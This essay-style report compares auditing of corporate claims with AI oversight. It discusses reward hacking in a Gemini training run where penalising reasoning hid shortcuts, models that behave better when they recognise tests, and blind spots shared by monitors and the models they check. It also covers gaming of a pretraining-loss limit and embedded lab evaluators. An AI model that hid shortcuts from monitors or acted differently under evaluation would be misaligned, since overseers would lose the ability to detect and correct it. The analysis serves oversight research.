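*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) suggests another use for openness. In some of its methods, the decision-maker occasionally announces that everyone will pass, so nobody has a reason to fake anything and the decision-maker can see what people are really like. An auditor could similarly collect data that it promises not to use in ratings, although companies would have to believe the promise.

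### When retraining helps

If re-audits show that the auditor is missing more false claims, the obvious response is to retrain it on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with a rule that relied heavily on a habit that was easy to change. The rule's average squared error was 0.27 before people responded to it and 3,961 afterwards. (They chose the example to show how badly standard methods can fail.)

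Retraining on only the latest round of data never solved the problem, because people changed their behaviour each time and the rule kept switching between giving the habit a high weight and a low one. Retraining on all the data so far did work, but it took more than 1,000 rounds to get close to the best possible result, which would be more than 1,000 years at one round per annual report.

A rule that accounted for how hard gaming is from the start had an error of only 1.9. When the researchers deliberately gave it wrong estimates of that difficulty, the error was 10.8, but two rounds of retraining reduced it to 2.5. Retraining therefore seems to work better as a correction to an auditor that already gives little weight to evidence that is easy to produce. It can also help with problems other than gaming, such as when companies start writing about a topic that was missing from the training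 data.

Retraining mostly moves the gaming elsewhere when the auditor keeps using the same cheap evidence. If the auditor learns to treat the phrase "advanced technologies" as a warning sign, a company's writing software will find another phrase. Retraining can make matters worse if the auditor learns from its own verdicts. In the example, the 60 false claims that passed would enter the training data as true, so the model would learn to treat the tricks behind them as signs of honesty. The random re-audits would correct only about 21 of those labels. Those 21 are still valuable for training because they show mistakes that the auditor's own verdicts don't reveal, but a new random sample is then needed to measure whether the auditor has improved.

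The team that fooled the old version can then try to fool the new one. If getting a false claim passed now takes three hours instead of two, the retraining has achieved little. Faking has become much harder if the team now needs someone at the gas supplier to help forge the supplier's records.

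## What this means for AI tools that oversee AI systems

AI companies use AI models to check other AI models. During training, one model may grade another's answers, and the grades determine how the second model changes. After deployment, a monitor may review a model's outputs and actions and flag anything suspicious. Like AI auditors of corporate claims, these overseers score a proxy, such as a written answer or a test result.

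The record on audited companies might help predict how well outsiders can check what AI companies report about their models and, less reliably, how models respond to being graded.

### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of shortcuts that earn a good grade without properly doing the task. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises 2025 OpenAI research in which a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of trick, and one that was also given the reasoning caught 95%.

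But a model may be able to change its words without changing its conduct, as a company can. Google ran into this problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's talk of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run. An overseer that counted such words would have seen a great improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

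Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in training, and the number grew in line with those signs, to 126. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, but those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model apparently still disclosed most of its shortcuts but used fewer of the telltale words. Companies did something similar when they dropped the negative words that trading software counted.

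In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. It may not have caused the extra shortcuts, since training can encourage those anyway. The run was small and not part of any production model's training, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

OpenAI's earlier research was slightly more hopeful. When researchers penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it cheated less often but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. Such a penalty may improve conduct somewhat, but it makes the remaining problems harder to find.

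Google cites its accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. An auditor of companies can follow a similar rule. It should reject the food manufacturer's 20% claim because of the bakery sale, but it shouldn't lower the company's score for printing the note that revealed the sale.

However, reasoning that is left alone can still be incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) showed that models can leave out what influenced them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to fit a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports more recent research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

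### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's defeat device worked by recognising the laboratory test. AI models can also behave differently when they notice that they are being evaluated or overseen. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI that showed this effect. The two organisations also found that, as training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

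This makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.2% of the tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate would be:

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%

That is just over a quarter of the true rate. If the next model behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.29%. The developer would appear to have halved the problem even though the model's conduct had not improved. Similarly, when an auditor flags companies less often, the companies may be behaving better or may only be getting better at avoiding detection.

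The explanation for Volkswagen's cars applies less well to AI models. The company installed its software deliberately, and the Indian farmers who moved their fires to later in the day may have been avoiding satellites or fines. A model could learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it, if the tests differ from real work in ways that affected its grades during training.

The remedy, measuring behaviour in ordinary use, does carry over to AI. It may even be easier there. Researchers had to fit instruments to cars and drive them, while a developer may already have records of real tasks and can run a copy of the model on them many times. But customers' privacy limits which records the developer can use, and a replayed task may still seem artificial if the websites or people involved no longer respond.

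### Where the analogy breaks down

Training gives a model far more practice against its overseer than a company gets against an auditor. Suppose a misleading kind of answer fools the grader once in 1,000 attempts. A company with the same odds, making one random attempt in each annual report, would need about 1,000 years to succeed. In a training run with 100,000 graded attempts, the model would fool the grader about 100 times, and each success would make that kind of answer more common. Companies can plan their attempts and learn from consultants, but they still get few chances to see what works.

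The overseer and the model may also share weaknesses, especially if one company built both from similar data. Suppose a model makes 1,000 serious errors and its overseer would normally miss 10% of them, or 100. If 300 of the errors fall in a blind spot the two share, the overseer misses all 300 plus 10% of the other 700, for a total of 370. It is unclear how many weaknesses real models and overseers share, so a developer should measure this instead of assuming that a second model provides an independent check.

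In other ways, a developer is in a much stronger position than a regulator. It can put thousands of copies of a model in slightly different situations and inspect their internal workings. It can also repeat the training with one thing changed. An auditor of carbon credits can never observe what a forest would have lost without the project, but Google could compare its model with one from a similar run. Repeating a very large training run would usually cost too much, so developers mostly have to rely on smaller runs and hope that the results hold at full scale.

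A model's reasoning may also be harder to fake than a company's report. Companies can edit every sentence before publication, but OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found in March 2026 that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This advantage varies between models and may not last. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control of its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps, which could leave developers with less of it to read as text.

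Comparing models to companies may well be misleading. A company knows what it emitted, cares about money and can weigh a possible fine before it lies. The earlier deterrence calculation depends on all three, and it implies that a regulator can check less often if it raises the penalty. But training changes a model in response to what the grader catches. If the grader catches only the obvious shortcuts, a harsher penalty may remove those and leave the rest, although the model might also generalise and take fewer shortcuts of every kind.

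The word "gaming" can also mislead, because it suggests an opponent with a plan. Sometimes the developer has rewarded the wrong thing, and should fix the reward before paying for stricter oversight. Researchers can also study directly how models respond to penalties, as Google did, without evidence about farmers or factory managers.

These objections mean that much of the economics doesn't apply to models, but the problem with proxies doesn't depend on motives. If a grade depends on something that can improve without better conduct, training can improve that instead of the conduct. Random re-checks with better evidence are just as useful for models as for companies.

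### A measure that rewards looking less capable

AI companies are themselves audited, so the comparison needs much less adjustment for them. One current dispute is over how to measure a model's capabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's hope that the measure would inform shared safety standards.

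In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does so on text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to what actually came next)

A model that gave each correct continuation a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69, while a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the first model would have a perplexity of 2. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better prediction.

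OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the company being audited supplied both the test and the results.

The past figures may be fairly trustworthy, because developers wanted a low loss and had little reason to make their models look worse. With a limit in place, a company close to it would instead gain from a higher loss, provided it could keep the model's useful abilities.

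Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss curve and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises them. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns from graded attempts. A company can change its measured loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

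The figures below show the first drawback. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A company that relied on reinforcement learning in this way could stay within the limit without falsifying anything.

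Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. Anyone would notice that, so they worry more about subtler versions. Technical auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. But a company might have a legitimate reason to change how it splits up text or what it trains the model to predict, and the auditors would have to decide whether that counted as gaming.

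They still support the proposal. They expect auditors to notice blatant manipulation, which would let developers improve the rule. They also think a third party could easily build a shared test. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, and oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. As with factories, extra measures help only if a company would have to fake each one separately. All of them would be weak if the company ran every test itself.

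### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators cannot measure what happens inside an AI company by satellite, so they need the company's cooperation. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let evaluators work in their offices, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff work on site with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its results, and that Anthropic can't veto them but can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

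OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. The pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

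| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people with access | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Task | Assess risks, including how far AI speeds up AI research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or oversight | Review OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules | On site, within an agreed scope |

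METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under this kind of access, shows the value of access and how redaction can reduce it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

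Access also let METR compare a public claim with the private version. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private report was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording matched its central estimate, so the claim wasn't false. But an AI auditor that read only the public report couldn't have known how close the figure was to two.

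Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster, which is a real concern for anyone who fears a race. METR could still state its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. An earlier METR review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions at Anthropic's request, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so readers may have to take more on trust as evaluators see more.

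METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it did use Anthropic's models for free. It also has other funding, having announced about $71 million in commitments in August. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but payment was only one part of the Gujarat reforms, which also assigned auditors at random and back-checked their readings. AI companies still decide which evaluators to invite and whether to invite them back, so an evaluator that depends on access has a reason to avoid offending them, even if they don't pay it.

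Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company to be a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The ban on vetoes answers part of this criticism, but only a law or binding contract could prevent the company from ending the arrangement.

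A partial remedy would be for someone other than the AI company to choose a second evaluator, who would repeat part of METR's work using the same internal data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, which would make it possible to compare their findings. The comparison would be less informative if the evaluators shared staff, funders and methods.

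Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors while arguing that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. Apollo had secured the right to explain its working conditions publicly, so outsiders can learn about such limits before a final report. If Apollo reaches no finding, outsiders should treat the result as missing data, not as a pass.
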